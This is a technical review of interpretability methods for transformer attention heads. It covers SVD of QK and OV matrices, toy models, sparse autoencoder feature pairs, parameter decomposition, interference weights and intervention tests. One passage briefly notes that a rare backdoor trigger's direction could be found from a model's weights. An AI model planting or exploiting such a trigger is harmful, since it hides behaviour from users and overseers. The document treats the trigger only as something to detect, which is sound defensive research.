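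In GPT-2 small, a QK matrix is a sum of 64 rank-one terms before anyone applies SVD, because each row of W_Q pairs with the same row of W_K. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix G,

Ω = W_Q^T W_K = (W_Q^T G)(G^−1 W_K),

so every choice of G gives another 64 terms that add up to exactly the same scores. SVD picks the terms whose query directions are perpendicular to each other and whose key directions are too. If a head matches features that are not perpendicular, some other choice of G would describe it better.

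When two singular values are equal, even this condition leaves the answer open. Suppose both equal σ, and rotate the two pairs of vectors by the same angle θ:

u_1′ = cos θ u_1 + sin θ u_2, u_2′ = −sin θ u_1 + cos θ u_2,

with v_1′ and v_2′ defined the same way. Multiplying out gives

σ(u_1′ v_1′^T + u_2′ v_2′^T) = σ(u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T),

because the cross terms cancel. Every angle therefore gives a valid SVD. The matrix determines the plane that u_1 and u_2 span, but the software's choice of vectors within it is arbitrary.

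Exact ties between singular values are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties cause a similar problem, because a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors a lot. The diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 0.99 has singular vectors along the two axes. Adding 0.01 to both of its zero entries rotates these vectors by 22.5 degrees. The same addition to a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5 and 0.5 rotates them by about 0.6 degrees.

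An attention head has many singular values within a limited range, so some must be close together. If 64 of them fell by a constant ratio from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between neighbors would be about 0.44 at the top and less than 0.03 at the bottom, so a little extra training could leave the top vectors almost unchanged and thoroughly mix the bottom ones. It is safer to treat singular vector pairs with nearly equal singular values as a group, because their combined contribution to an attention score is much more stable than any single pair's contribution.

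### A toy model with known features

Franco and colleagues make the most detailed case that singular vectors do match features. They used a toy model in which they could observe both. Each token is a vector Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions and f lists how strongly each feature is present. The model learns to reconstruct f from the token, and an attention head learns to match a target pattern of attention. The target score for a query r and a key s is

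Σ_ij T_ij f_i^(r) f_j^(s),

where T_ij is the amount that feature i in the query and feature j in the key should add. The model learns W and Ω together, so the features can move as well as the singular vectors.

Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then added a head that should attend when the query contains feature w_0 and the key contains w_1. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, whose left vector matched w_0 and whose right vector matched w_1. Both features had also become perpendicular to the other 18.

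A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, with target strengths falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. In a run with four pairs, the strongest pair matched first. Its left singular vector settled around step 1,500. The next left singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, and the corresponding feature then shifted abruptly. The match held across five random seeds and a wide range of settings, but broke down when features appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens.

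The unequal target strengths make it easier for SVD to recover the features. If two pairs had the same strength, the ideal Ω would have two equal singular values, and SVD could return any rotation of those pairs' features, even if the model had learned them perfectly.

Franco and colleagues propose that the reconstruction loss pushes the head's features apart, and they prove a version of this for two pairs of features. Language models aren't trained with this loss, although their training also favors keeping features distinguishable. The toy model also has only one head, whereas a feature in a language model may serve dozens of heads and MLP layers, and may not be able to become perpendicular to everything else that each of them reads.

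### A singular vector as a detector

Franco and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact form of the singular vectors when a head matches one pair of features. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in queries and the columns of Y those that can appear in keys. The head should give a score of 1 to x_1 with y_1 and 0 to every other combination, so

X^T Ω Y = T,

where T has a 1 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by X on the left and Y^T on the right gives

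Σ_X Ω Σ_Y = x_1 y_1^T, with Σ_X = X X^T and Σ_Y = Y Y^T.

Solving for Ω gives a matrix of rank one:

Ω ∝ (Σ_X^−1 x_1)(Σ_Y^−1 y_1)^T.

The leading left singular vector therefore points along Σ_X^−1 x_1, and the leading right singular vector points along Σ_Y^−1 y_1. Multiplying by these inverses, which Franco and colleagues call whitening, corrects for overlap between features.

For example, suppose the two query features are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X^−1 x_1 = (1, −0.75), which is (0.8, −0.6) at unit length. Its cosine with x_1 is 0.8, and its dot product with x_2 is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the head read along x_1 instead, x_2 would add 0.6 to the projection. The singular vector is therefore a better detector of x_1 than x_1 itself, even though the model stores the feature along x_1.

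Multiplying by Σ_X undoes the whitening and recovers the stored direction, since Σ_X (0.8, −0.6) = (0.8, 0), which is parallel to x_1. In a real model Σ_X is unknown, but in the theorem's setting, where features appear independently and equally often, it is proportional to the covariance of the stream vectors, which an analyst could measure. Using this covariance would require data, and it would give only an approximation because real features are neither independent nor equally common.

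If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector matches x_1 exactly, but the detector may be less selective. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other are evenly spread, so the singular vector for x_1 is x_1 itself, which has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the other two.

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that training has a unique optimum. The loss is lowest only when the head's attention equals the target attention, and softmax gives equal attention only if the two sets of scores differ by a constant. If Ω is the head's matrix and Ω_T is the target, then at the optimum r^T (Ω − Ω_T)(s_j − s_1) = 0 for every query and every pair of keys. Since the queries and the key differences each span the whole space, Ω must equal Ω_T. But the proof assumes that the target is the whitened matrix. With more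 features than dimensions, generally no matrix can produce exactly 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for all the others. The whitened matrix is the least-squares approximation to this ideal pattern, so it is a sensible target, but the theorem does not show that a head trained on the ideal pattern would learn it.

Theorem 1 also covers only one pair of features. With two pairs, the singular vectors may not match the features. Suppose the head must match x_1 with y_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 with y_2 = (0, 1), equally strongly. The matrix that does this has rows (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1.25). Its top left singular vector is (1, −2)/√5, which has a cosine of 0.45 with x_1 and −0.45 with x_2. Its top right singular vector is (1, −1)/√2, which is proportional to y_1 − y_2, even though the key features are perpendicular. The singular vectors therefore mix the two pairs, although the head responds to each pair separately.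 This doesn't happen in the toy model, because the features become perpendicular during training.

### Unevenly spread features

Franco and colleagues also bound the mismatch for one pair when the features are not quite evenly spread. They write Σ_X as (N/D)(I + E_X) for N features in D dimensions, so the size of E_X measures the unevenness. If it is c for both queries and keys, the sine of the angle between a feature and its singular vector is less than

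τ / (1 − τ), where τ = 4c² + 4c.

A sine never exceeds 1, so this bound is informative only when c is below about 0.11. With 24,576 SAE directions per layer standing in for the features of GPT-2 small, the measured values of c were between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this model.

Franco and colleagues got a more favourable result when they fixed the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction until they were about as uneven as GPT-2's, and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. However, this score takes the best match among ten perpendicular vectors in ten dimensions, and even a random direction would average about 0.61. Undoing the whitening improved the match significantly, which supports the formula in Theorem 1.

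They also found matches with rotary position encoding when they used the QK matrix for a token attending to itself. The model placed features that should work at any distance in slowly rotating coordinates, and a feature pair whose target depended on distance in coordinates that rotated at the corresponding speed.

### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues tested a prediction rather than observing the features of real language models directly. If singular vectors match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that a head responds to, then only a few singular pairs should contribute much to relative attention (a key's score minus the average score of the other keys).

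They followed 12 heads from the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M through its training checkpoints, using one prompt about Simon and Andrew. The contributions became concentrated in a few singular pairs as training progressed, although some heads showed this less clearly. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2 small, they averaged over 128 IOI prompts and again found that few singular vectors were needed in most cases, though the number differed clearly between heads.

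These counts can look small because of cancellation, as in Franco and Crovella's earlier trace. The researchers therefore also computed

S = (mean of |t_k|)² / (mean of t_k²),

where t_k is the contribution of pair k. S is 1 when all contributions have the same magnitude, and 1/64 when only one of 64 is nonzero. Since it uses magnitudes, large positive and negative terms can't cancel. For the terms 5, 5, 5, −5, −5, −5 and 1, a single term reaches the total, but S is 0.91. In Pythia, S also fell during training.

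A few large singular values could produce such sparsity in any head. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues kept the singular values and randomly rotated both sets of singular vectors. S no longer fell, so the sparsity depends on the directions of the vectors, not just on the sizes of the singular values.

This is stronger evidence than Millidge and Black got from random matrices, because the control keeps the head's spectrum and the model's activations. But the rotated matrix no longer computes the head's scores. A closer control would use random choices of G, which change the terms and leave Ω unchanged. The result also doesn't show that each active singular vector stands for a single feature. If two features always appear together in IOI prompts, a vector that mixes them would give an equally sparse result. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead match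 directions that many features share.

In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values, so reading only the top vectors would often miss them. Low-rank approximations of QK matrices are risky for the same reason, because they discard the smallest terms first. Ranking pairs of singular vectors by their contribution on actual text avoids the problem but loses some of the advantage of reading weights without data.

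The finding also differs from the toy model, where the most important pairs had the largest singular values. If the absolute gaps between singular values shrink as the values get smaller, as in the example of steadily falling singular values, the weak pairs that contribute most in Pythia would also have the least stable singular vectors.

### Crowded heads and shared directions

A head in GPT-2 small that uses more than 64 pairs of features cannot give each its own singular pair. Franco and colleagues tested this in the toy model by giving a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs to match. The strongest pairs still had their own singular vectors, but the weakest all shared the last one, and the head could no longer distinguish them. If (x_5, y_5) and (x_6, y_6) share a singular pair, a query with x_5 can score highly on a key with y_6. Their finding that most vectors still match one feature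 is encouraging, but the largest contributions in Pythia often come from vectors with small singular values, which are the ones that features share in the toy model.

A head can also treat many features alike. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head that helps Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku select the answer to multiple-choice questions. The head's key weights map a "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, although these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. If a head responds equally to n perpendicular key features, its right singular vector is their sum scaled to unit length, which has a cosine of only 1/√n with each feature, or 0.2 for 25 features.

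Whether this is a mismatch depends on what the analyst is looking for. The singular vector correctly describes what the head responds to, something like "relevant content", but it does not match any of the separate features that other parts of the model can read. Luger and colleagues suspect that this head has one general function but say they are not fully convinced.

Another head that Luger and colleagues studied has three unrelated behaviours. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a split word, and a newline to an earlier one. SVD might separate these behaviours if they use perpendicular directions with different strengths. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The activations for the three behaviours formed distinct clusters, while the answer-selection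 head's activations formed one continuous cloud.

Heads that compare tokens along many dimensions pose a different problem. An idealised duplicate-token head would have Ω = cP, where P projects onto the subspace that the head compares. Every nonzero singular value is then c, so any orthonormal basis of the subspace is a valid set of singular vectors, and no individual vector has a special role. Something similar may apply to another head in *HeadVis*, which helps detect places that do not belong together. After Luger and colleagues subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. This relation holds across many countries, and it is unclear why any one singular vector should represent a particular country.

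### Functions spread over several heads

All these decompositions treat one head at a time, but a function may be spread across several. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary evidence of this from an 18-layer transformer. They trained a multi-token transcoder, a network that approximates an attention layer using 100,000 features, each of which moves information through a learned mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features seemed harder to interpret.

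Functions may extend across layers too. A sparse autoencoder trained on the attention values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer, with the same error. An SVD of one head could find at most one piece of such a function. Analysts could look for matching singular vectors in different heads, and Franco and colleagues note that some vectors are nearly identical across heads.

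Jermyn and colleagues also tried to explain attention with learned pairs of query and key directions. As in the SVD, each pair contributes a product of two projections, but the directions need not be perpendicular. They could not find a setup that matched the original attention patterns well with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. In almost every variation, about 1,000 pairs involved in continuing repeated sequences accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention. They suspect that single directions may be too simple to model attention and have moved on to larger subspaces, but they think a training problem is also possible.

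The apparent conflict with the one to four vectors in Pythia may come from the difference in tasks. Franco and colleagues explained attention on selected token pairs in heads already known to matter for IOI, whereas Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns. A few directions may be enough to explain a head's attention on many individual token pairs, but not everything the head does.

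### Feature pairs from sparse autoencoders

If features need not be perpendicular, researchers can instead find them first and then apply the QK matrix to them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah explains that the 2021 framework relied on eigenvalues partly because researchers then had no way to extract features from superposition. He now describes a copying head as one that turns a feature for seeing X into a feature for saying X.

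Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply this approach to attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE writes the query as a sum of feature directions d_i with activations a_i, and the key as a sum of directions d_j with activations b_j. The score is then

Σ_ij a_i b_j (d_i^T Ω d_j) + terms for biases and SAE errors.

A model's features can overlap, and there can be far more of them than the head has dimensions. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", where the model predicts "Sue" after a second "Aunt Mary". They found that "Mary" in the query interacted with "token after Mary" in the key, and that features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. The cross terms were weak, so at least two separate interactions determined the attention score. SVD would separate them only if the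 features were close to perpendicular and the interactions differed in strength.

Interventions support these explanations. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended when the stated colour matched the fruit, and another when it did not. Replacing yellow features with red ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

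In this second example, the QK matrices' eigenvalues were mostly positive for the matching heads and mostly negative for the mismatching ones. This overall sign pattern agreed with the feature analysis, but it does not show that any single eigenvector is a feature.

This method has considerable drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, and whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct goes into error terms. In a multiple-choice example, these errors prevented them from tracing how the model computed the "correct answer" features. The method also explains attention scores but not attention itself, which depends on competition between keys. Finding important inhibitory effects still requires manual inspection. If 100 features are active on each token, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, compared with 64 singular pairs in GPT-2 small.

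Comparing singular vectors with SAE features means comparing two imperfect methods. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so they can miss a direction that matters to a head but accounts for little activity. Luger and colleagues' answer-selection head may also use a broader concept than any single SAE feature describes.

### Decomposing parameters into more parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, like SVD, but learns which parts matter from the model's behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

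W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_c^T,

which looks like an SVD. But the vectors need not be perpendicular, and there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns.

The method is trained to find parts that the model needs only occasionally. A separate network estimates how important each part is at each token. The method then weakens the parts rated unimportant, partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that changes the model's output most, and penalises any change. It tests combinations because removing two parts that cancel could have no effect, even if removing either one alone would change the output. Other penalties favour using few parts at a time.

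Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts across 24 matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The number in use stayed roughly constant when they varied the number allowed from half to four times as many. In the transcoders they compared, the number in use grew with dictionary size. This is some evidence that the method finds parts of the model rather than arbitrary subdivisions.

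The same parts also split the QK matrix of each head h into pairs:

Ω^h = Σ_c Σ_c′ V_Q,c (U_Q,c^h · U_K,c′^h) V_K,c′^T.

Rotary position encoding adds a rotation between the two U vectors. In the second layer, the query matrix had 15 parts in use and the key matrix had 48, giving 720 possible pairs. Both matrices have 768 dimensions, so at least by this method's count, there were no more functions than dimensions.

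Most of these parts spanned several heads. One query part and one key part interacted strongly at short distances, and removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another query part, mainly in two heads, helped detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". A separate SVD of each head would split these functions among the heads.

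The decomposition is much less exact than an SVD. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All learned parts | 2.72 | 82 |
| Important parts in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
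| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The important parts alone therefore leave out much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for damaging combinations of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues call unimportant. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, compared with about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

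Some parts also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their projection was strongly positive or strongly negative. Singular vectors have the same ambiguity. Unlike SVD, the method requires training data and balancing several loss terms.

### Evidence that would decide between them

A fair comparison would apply every method to the same heads and the same ordinary text, and count how many terms each needs to predict the attention pattern to a given accuracy. It should include singular pairs, SAE feature pairs, learned parameter parts and the terms from many random choices of G. If singular pairs needed no fewer terms than random ones, the case for SVD would be weak. If they did almost as well as learned pairs, they would be the better default because they take less compute to find.

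The count should also reflect how many terms were available, because a method with a large dictionary can find a short explanation partly by having more terms to choose from. Specifying three terms out of 64 takes about 15 bits, whereas specifying three out of the 100 million feature pairs from two dictionaries of 10,000 features each takes about 77.

Because prediction alone would not show which directions the model uses, researchers could also label each term using one set of texts, delete it, and check on new texts whether attention changes only where the label applies. They could repeat this after rotating the singular vectors within a group that has nearly equal singular values. If the rotated directions had equally specific effects, the group would be the right unit to study. If one direction had much more specific effects than the others, that would be evidence that the direction is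 a feature, whether or not it is a singular vector.

Toy models could test the remaining assumptions, because their features are known. Researchers could give Franco and colleagues' model several heads that need the same features in different combinations, equally strong feature pairs, and a next-token loss instead of a reconstruction loss. If the features still became perpendicular and matched singular vectors up to ties, the argument for a match in language models would be much stronger. If the features did not become perpendicular, researchers could test whether undoing the whitening recovers them, or whether only a method that doesn't require perpendicular directions does.

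## What a reading of one component says about model behaviour

If a head's singular vectors matched the features it uses, an analyst could describe exactly how the head would respond to any input. That description still wouldn't include which inputs the head receives or how much its response changes the model's answer. Researchers disagree about how much of this missing information can be learned from the weights alone.

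### Strong directions and common inputs

Take a bilinear layer with two input coordinates and the interaction matrix Q = diag(4, 1), so that its output is

x^T Q x = 4x_1² + x_2².

Suppose one output of a bilinear layer is 4x_1² + x_2². The top eigenvector lies along x_1, and its eigenvalue is four times the other one. If x_1² averages 0.01 on real text and x_2² averages 1, the mean output is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 = 1.04, and the top eigenvector contributes only 0.04 of it. An analyst who kept only that eigenvector would miss about 96% of the mean output, even though the full decomposition is exact for every input.

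In general, the mean output is trace(QC), where Q comes from the layer's weights and C = E[x x^T] holds the average products of the input coordinates. C depends on the text and on how the earlier layers process it, so the same layer can rely on different eigenvectors of Q in two collections of text.

Averages can also mislead, because a small constant value and a large rare one can have the same mean. The mean of x_1² is 0.01 if x_1 is always 0.1, but also if x_1 is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. In the second case, the top eigenvector contributes nothing on almost every token, but it contributes 400 on the rare one, compared with about 1 from the other eigenvector. If the rare token is a backdoor trigger, it may be the one the analyst most needs to know about. The analyst can find the eigenvector from the weights even without a text that contains the trigger.

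### Weighting a matrix by its inputs

One remedy is to decompose the weights and the input statistics together. For an OV matrix M, the analyst multiplies by the symmetric square root of C and takes the SVD of M C^(1/2) instead of M. This works because, for any approximation M′,

E‖(M − M′)x‖² = ‖(M − M′) C^(1/2)‖²,

where the norm on the right is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If C is invertible, keeping the first k terms of the weighted SVD and then undoing the weighting gives the matrix of rank k with the smallest mean squared error on the data. The ordinary SVD has this property only when the inputs spread evenly in all directions.

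If diag(4, 1) were an OV matrix with the same inputs as before, the weighted matrix would be diag(0.4, 1), which reverses the order of the two directions. For a bilinear layer, the corresponding matrix is C^(1/2) Q C^(1/2). In the example this is diag(0.04, 1), and its eigenvalues add up to the mean output of 1.04. A QK matrix needs separate statistics for queries and keys. It is best to subtract the average key first, since softmax cancels any component that all keys share. Even then, the weighted singular values give the mean squared score only if queries and keys vary independently, which they do not when they come from the same text.

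The weighted read directions are generally not perpendicular. Their projections are uncorrelated across the data instead, which may suit a head whose features overlap.

The drawback is that the weights depend on a dataset, so a direction that never occurs in the sample gets a weight of zero, however strongly the head would respond to it. Because C contains only averages, a rare large input can get the same weight as a constant small one. The weights measure how much a head writes, regardless of whether later layers use it. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained do take the model's output into account, but only for one task at a time.

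### Interference between features

Data also matter for interpreting connections between features, because superposition produces some connections that serve no purpose. Suppose a model stores three features in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, then reads each one back with a dot product and a ReLU. Multiplying the storage and readout matrices gives the virtual weights, which are the effective connections between features. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. When only feature 1 is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the negative values. When features 1 and 2 are active together, each is read back as 0.5 instead of 1.

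The −0.5 entries are interference weights, a by-product of fitting three features into two dimensions, though an analyst reading these weights might conclude that the features are meant to inhibit each other. SVD cannot remove the −0.5 entries. The ideal matrix for this task is the identity, which has rank 3, but the model's matrix has rank 2, with two equal singular values of 1.5. Dropping one of those would make the features overlap more.

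*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a model of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. It discusses two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal ones. Under the second, which the paper mostly uses, a virtual weight is interference if setting it alone to zero does not increase the loss.

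When another copy was trained from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would discard some useful ones and keep some interference.

Testing every virtual weight is impractical in a large model, because tens of millions of features would give hundreds of trillions of pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect across the data. They suggest that interference weights may matter less than useful ones for alignment, but say this needs serious scrutiny, partly because interference may be one cause of adversarial examples. They call the whole note preliminary and have low confidence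 in its claims.

### A harmful weight in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads, and no biases or normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, keeping the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

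One weight connects the token "IN" to the next token "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" to any logit, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it changes the model's output, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activity s to the logit of token j, the effectiveness is

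½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the probability that the model gives token j. This explains how the largest weight can have little effect. If p_j is one in a million whenever the source is active, p_j(1 − p_j) is 90,000 times smaller than at a probability of 10%. Tripling the weight makes up for only a factor of nine. The effectiveness of the "utions" weight was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

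In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect. The remaining weights, about 40%, were harmful on average, although many of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was only about 8% of the total help, so the harmful weights were mostly weak. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range, where a weight's effectiveness did not show whether it helped or harmed.

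Removing the least effective weights first did little damage at the start. Random guessing gives this model's vocabulary a loss of 8.32, and the model's own loss is 3.38:

| Virtual weights removed (%) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.0001 |
| 70 | 0.01 |
| 85 | 0.07 |

Removing weights by size did far worse. Even so, 15% of 331 million weights is about 50 million, many more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that making the model readable will require a better basis rather than better filtering. Training stopped while the loss was still falling, so a fully trained model might contain a different share of harmful weights.

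### Features of the activations and features of the model

Weights can show connections that a model never uses, and activations can show unused structure too. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation tend to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model".

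If every input (x, y) in the data falls on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in the activations even if the model treats x and y as unrelated, and an analyst may take it for something the model has learned. Sparse methods can also choose the wrong units. If a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, an SAE can describe each object with one active feature, such as "red square". Later layers may instead read colour and shape separately, which would take two active features per object. A penalty on the number of active features favours the first description, whichever one the model uses.

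Another example is an MLP that computes x² from a single number using ten ReLU units. Its activations occupy up to ten dimensions, but the next matrix uses only one direction, the weighted sum that approximates x². The activations alone don't distinguish this direction from the others. The Apollo researchers expect the problem to be much harder when many such computations overlap, because the unused directions may also have top examples that look meaningful.

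Critics replied that the title is overstated. One argued that an analyst can learn nothing about safety without the data, because a classifier with the same weights may be harmless or dangerous depending on what it separates. A second commenter thought it valuable to learn that a model represents "red" and "square" even if it stores them in some other combination. In that case, an analyst could recover the effect of "red" by combining the effects of red squares and red circles.

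The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. They said that if an analyst has to study later computations to find the right units, decomposing the activations alone has not worked. They agreed that their argument is not conclusive and that standard transcoders and crosscoders share some of these problems.

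In the x² example, the next layer's weight matrix has rank 1, so its SVD has a single read vector, which gives the one direction that matters. But someone who saw only this vector would have no reason to call it "x²" without running the network or working out the preceding layer. Using singular vectors avoids mistaking a pattern in the data for part of the model, but labelling them with text makes the reading partly dependent on data again.

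### From a component to the output

A head can score a key highly without the score having much effect. Let A_k be the head's attention on key k and v_k what its OV matrix writes for that key. The head's output is h = Σ_k A_k v_k, and raising key k's scaled score by a small amount δ changes it by about

δ A_k (v_k − h).

Adding a small amount δ to a head's attention score for key k changes the head's output h by approximately δ A_k (v_k − h), where A_k is the attention weight on the key and v_k is its OV output. This change is close to zero if the head ignores the key, but also if it attends to almost nothing else, since h is then nearly v_k. With two keys, the change is δ A_k (1 − A_k) times the difference between their OV outputs, so it is about 25 times smaller at an attention weight of 0.99 than at 0.5. If the two keys have the same OV output, moving attention between them does not change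 h. A singular pair may therefore account for most of a score and still have little influence on the head's output.

Normalisation makes each component's effect depend on the others. Suppose the residual stream vector has length 10, a head adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, and the entries of each vector average zero. The sum has length 14.1, so after normalisation every earlier contribution is 29% smaller. The head therefore shrinks the logit differences those contributions produce, even if the unembedding maps the head's own output to zero. Folding layer normalisation into the weights leaves out this rescaling, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a reading of one head's weights omits it too. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model without normalisation.

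In their model, the top output of a single path can also differ from the model's prediction. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the token after "IN" is "E". The direct path from the current token and position to the output scored " Mrs" highest, the attention heads scored "ely" highest, and the MLP scored "ATION" highest. No path ranked "E" first, but each scored it fairly highly, and together they made it the top prediction.

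The effects of different paths can also cancel. One transcoder feature in the same model is active on newlines, typically in blocks of code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with nearly the opposite effect (a straight-line fit between the two inputs had a slope of −0.993). The sum of the two inputs was roughly constant and supplied at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature, so an analyst who looked only at the largest weights might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The negative weights from other whitespace tokens were more useful, since they stop the feature from responding to those tokens in similar contexts.

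Other heads may compensate when an analyst removes a component, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. If a head adds 2 to the correct name's logit and removing it causes backups to add 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5. The head's direct effect is 2, and its total effect under that intervention is 0.5. Reading the head's OV matrix can at best predict the direct effect.

### What interventions establish

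Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the output. A large change shows that the model's answer depends on that contribution, at least on the prompts tested. A small change is harder to interpret, because the component may be unused or other components may have compensated for its removal. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting a projection to zero can produce a residual stream vector that does not occur in normal operation, which may cause some of the damage. The projection's average over many prompts, or its value on a similar prompt, is usually a safer replacement.

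A component whose ablation has no effect on average may still have large effects on individual tokens that cancel out. Turner and colleagues found that a single virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they needed a lot of text to determine even the sign of its average effect.

Swapping along one direction is a more specific test. For a unit vector v and stream vectors x_A and x_B from two prompts, the analyst replaces x_A with

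x_A + (v · x_B − v · x_A) v.

Replacing prompt A's value along v with prompt B's leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the model then gives prompt B's answer, the value along v is enough to switch the answer in the context of prompt A, but this does not show that the model reads v itself. If a later component reads a direction w whose cosine with v is 0.8, the swap changes the projection onto w by 80% of the change along v, which may be enough to switch the answer. The Apollo researchers raised a version of this objection when a commenter proposed steering as a test of whether a model uses a feature. The swap can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive, an effect called the subspace illusion, which Merullo and colleagues checked for.

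Commenters on the Apollo post also discussed why the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it. If later layers read two features along overlapping directions, adding the first direction to the residual stream also changes the second reading. The adversarial masks for bilinear layers avoided this because each was perpendicular to the other eigenvectors. A plain edit along a singular vector isn't constrained in this way, so it may change unintended behaviours as well. Checking unrelated behaviours helps detect this.

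Random-direction controls show whether an effect is larger than that of an arbitrary change, but they are easy to make too weak. In GPT-2 small, a random direction carries on average only 1/768 (0.13%) of a residual stream vector's squared length. Deleting it removes almost nothing, so deleting nearly any direction with large activations will have more effect. A fairer control would use random directions from the space the head reads and match the amount of activity removed. If deleting these has less effect than deleting a singular vector, the difference must come from the singular vector's direction, not the size of the edit.

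Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to v, so even a good random control can show only that v does better than unrelated directions, not that it does better than a direction 20 degrees away. Testing rotations of v by increasing angles would show how precisely the intervention locates the direction that matters.

### A bound on dropped singular values

Interventions cover only the prompts that someone tests. A mathematical bound can cover every possible input, although it may be too loose to be useful. The simplest case is dropping all singular pairs of a QK matrix whose singular values are at most σ. The dropped terms add up to a matrix R whose largest singular value is at most σ, so for any query r and key s,

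|r^T R s| ≤ σ ‖r‖ ‖s‖.

In GPT-2 small, with unit gains, each normalised vector has length √768, so the product of two lengths is 768. If σ is 0.01, a raw score can change by up to 7.68, or 0.96 after the usual division by 8. If one key's score rises by 0.96 and another's falls by the same amount, the difference between them shifts by 1.92, which multiplies the odds between the keys by e^1.92, or nearly 7. Singular values that look negligible could therefore change which key gets most of the attention.

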